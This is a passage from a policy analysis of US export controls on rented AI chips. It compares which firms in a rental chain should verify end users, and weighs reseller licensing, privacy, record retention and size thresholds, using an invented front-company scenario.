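The cost depends largely on how many companies need a license. The i2Coalition found more than 17,000 American companies in the census category that covers computing infrastructure and web hosting. If each inspector could visit 50 companies a year, inspecting all of them annually would take about 340 inspectors. If only companies that resell large amounts of AI compute needed a license, and there were 500 of them, ten inspectors would be enough. Tan notes that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing its hardware controls, so even ten might be hard to find.

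BIS would have trouble making a Singapore reseller apply for an American license. But it could require neoclouds, as a condition of getting chips, to sell only through registered resellers. A reseller that wanted to resell their compute would then have to register.

An industry body might be able to run part of such a system. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) studied a "consortium" approach that might exempt providers from the identification rules proposed in 2024. A consortium would probably understand the market better than a government agency, but if it also vetted resellers, its members would be judging their own customers.

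### What each option would find in the invented chain

In the table, the front company claims to be a film studio, has revenue of $900,000 and rents 800 chips for a year. The developer's engineers log in on the first day and need 100 days to train their model. In the last column, the developer's agent also controls the reseller. The entries assume that every other firm does its job competently.

| Who has the duty | If only the front company lies | If the reseller lies too |
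|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Nobody finds the developer, because the seller asked before the rental | Nobody |
| Singapore company, as owner | Nobody, because it cannot see the users | Nobody |
| Neocloud, as operator | Neocloud, before the first login if it asks who is paying, or within weeks from the logins | Neocloud, perhaps within weeks from the logins |
| Reseller | Reseller, before the first login if it asks who is paying | Nobody |
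| Every firm, with different jobs | Reseller before the first login, or neocloud within weeks | Neocloud, perhaps within weeks |
| Reseller with a license | Reseller before the first login, or perhaps an inspector during the run | Licensing agency if it discovers who owns the reseller, or perhaps an inspector |

In these results, the neocloud matters most because it can still notice the developer and cut off its access after everyone below it in the rental chain has lied. The reseller helps mainly by stopping some rentals before they start.

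If the front company were an established software firm, only the logins might expose the developer, so a duty on the reseller alone would be much weaker than one that also covered the neocloud.

### What Congress and industry would leave open

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have mostly argued that BIS should have clear power over rented compute, without settling which firm should identify the user. In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and people from three other organizations wrote to Senate leaders, citing Chinese companies such as Tencent and iFlytek that had used Nvidia chips through cloud providers. They stressed that the bill would not itself create new restrictions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focused on which services the bill should cover.

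Tan expects that cloud providers would have to verify both buyers and end users if BIS used the new power. The bill would also let BIS regulate remote access to chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not appear to cover. Tan favors dealing with American and foreign data centers together, because restricted companies could otherwise switch to renting in the United States.

In 2024, large cloud companies wanted less customer identification overall. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, preferred programs that detect abuse and warned that identity checks could expand the market for stolen identities. That risk is serious for small accounts, but a hidden developer renting 800 chips would need $14 million as well as a stolen identity, and the payment could leave a trail.

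A joint letter from CCIA and other trade associations asked the Commerce Department to consider requiring AI training reports only for countries of concern. Voci suggested limiting identification in the same way, or at least exempting customers from allies and free-trade partners. But a provider cannot know the real user's country until it has identified that user. Voci's exemption could have covered the front company in Singapore, which has a free-trade agreement with the United States.

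### Privacy and who keeps the records

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected most strongly to the AI training reports in the 2024 proposal, which would have given customer details to the government. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, generally requires officials to get a subpoena, court order or warrant for such records. CDT did not think keeping the records would break this law. A duty to identify the user and keep a file is therefore easier to defend legally than a duty to report every large customer.

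CDT also worried that collections of names, addresses and payment details would attract hackers and endanger people such as journalists and dissidents. A duty on every firm would increase that risk if each firm kept copies of the same passports. The reseller could keep the documents and send the neocloud only the customer company's name, its owners and the date of the check. Officials could still get the documents from the reseller.

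How long to keep the records is harder to settle. CDT thought two years after an account closed was too long, and BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days. In the Megaspeed case, at least four months passed between the start of the Commerce Department's investigation and its request for Nvidia's sales records. With a 90-day limit, a reseller could easily have deleted its file on a front company before an investigator asked for it.

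### Small firms and size thresholds

Lawmakers could reduce the cost and the loss of privacy by exempting small rentals. The table compares the Commerce Department's $39 estimate with the $4,500 at the top of the banks' range, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Rental | Price | A $39 check adds | A $4,500 check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for five hours | $10 | 390% | 45,000% |
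| 16 chips for a month | $23,400 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 100 chips for a year | $1.75 million | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| 800 chips for a year | $14 million | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

A thorough check isn't worth the cost when a customer rents one chip for an afternoon, but it is affordable when a customer rents 100 chips for a year. Industry's complaints about cost are therefore much stronger for small rentals.

Small providers also have to pay compliance staff however few customers they have. A team costing $500,000 a year would take 2.9 percent of the revenue of a neocloud that rented out 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour, but only 0.003 percent of the revenue of a cloud company that rented out a million chips on the same terms. A duty that ignored size could push customers toward the largest clouds. Voci asked for lighter requirements based on a provider's size, products and risk.

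For export controls, lawmakers should base the exemption from the identification duty on the size of the rental rather than the size of the provider. If small providers were exempt, a developer could avoid identification by renting from a small reseller. Lawmakers could still help small firms by letting several of them share an independent checking service.

How lawmakers measure a rental also matters. BSA suggested limiting AI training reports to customers with access to very large amounts of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. The developer in the invented chain would fall far below that and go unreported. Egan and Heim also proposed a threshold based on total operations, with warnings when a customer had used 50 and 80 percent of it. A threshold based on the number of chips would let the neocloud check the developer before the first login.

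A customer can try to avoid any threshold by splitting its order. If the full check started at 100 chips, a developer that wanted 800 would need at least nine smaller accounts to avoid it. If the developer used them all to train one model, the neocloud might notice that nine supposedly unrelated customers were exchanging large amounts of data. Someone who only wanted to run copies of a finished model could split the order with less risk of being noticed.

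Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below or far above their threshold, with few borderline cases. They were thinking of companies training the largest models, not of a thief running a stolen model on two servers.

A full check starting at 16 chips would cover that thief but could add 19 percent to an honest customer's monthly bill. Egan and Heim suggested basic identification for everyone and a thorough check only for large users. The basic check might cover little more than a name and a payment method. It would not stop a thief with a stolen identity, but it would at least give an investigator a payment to trace.
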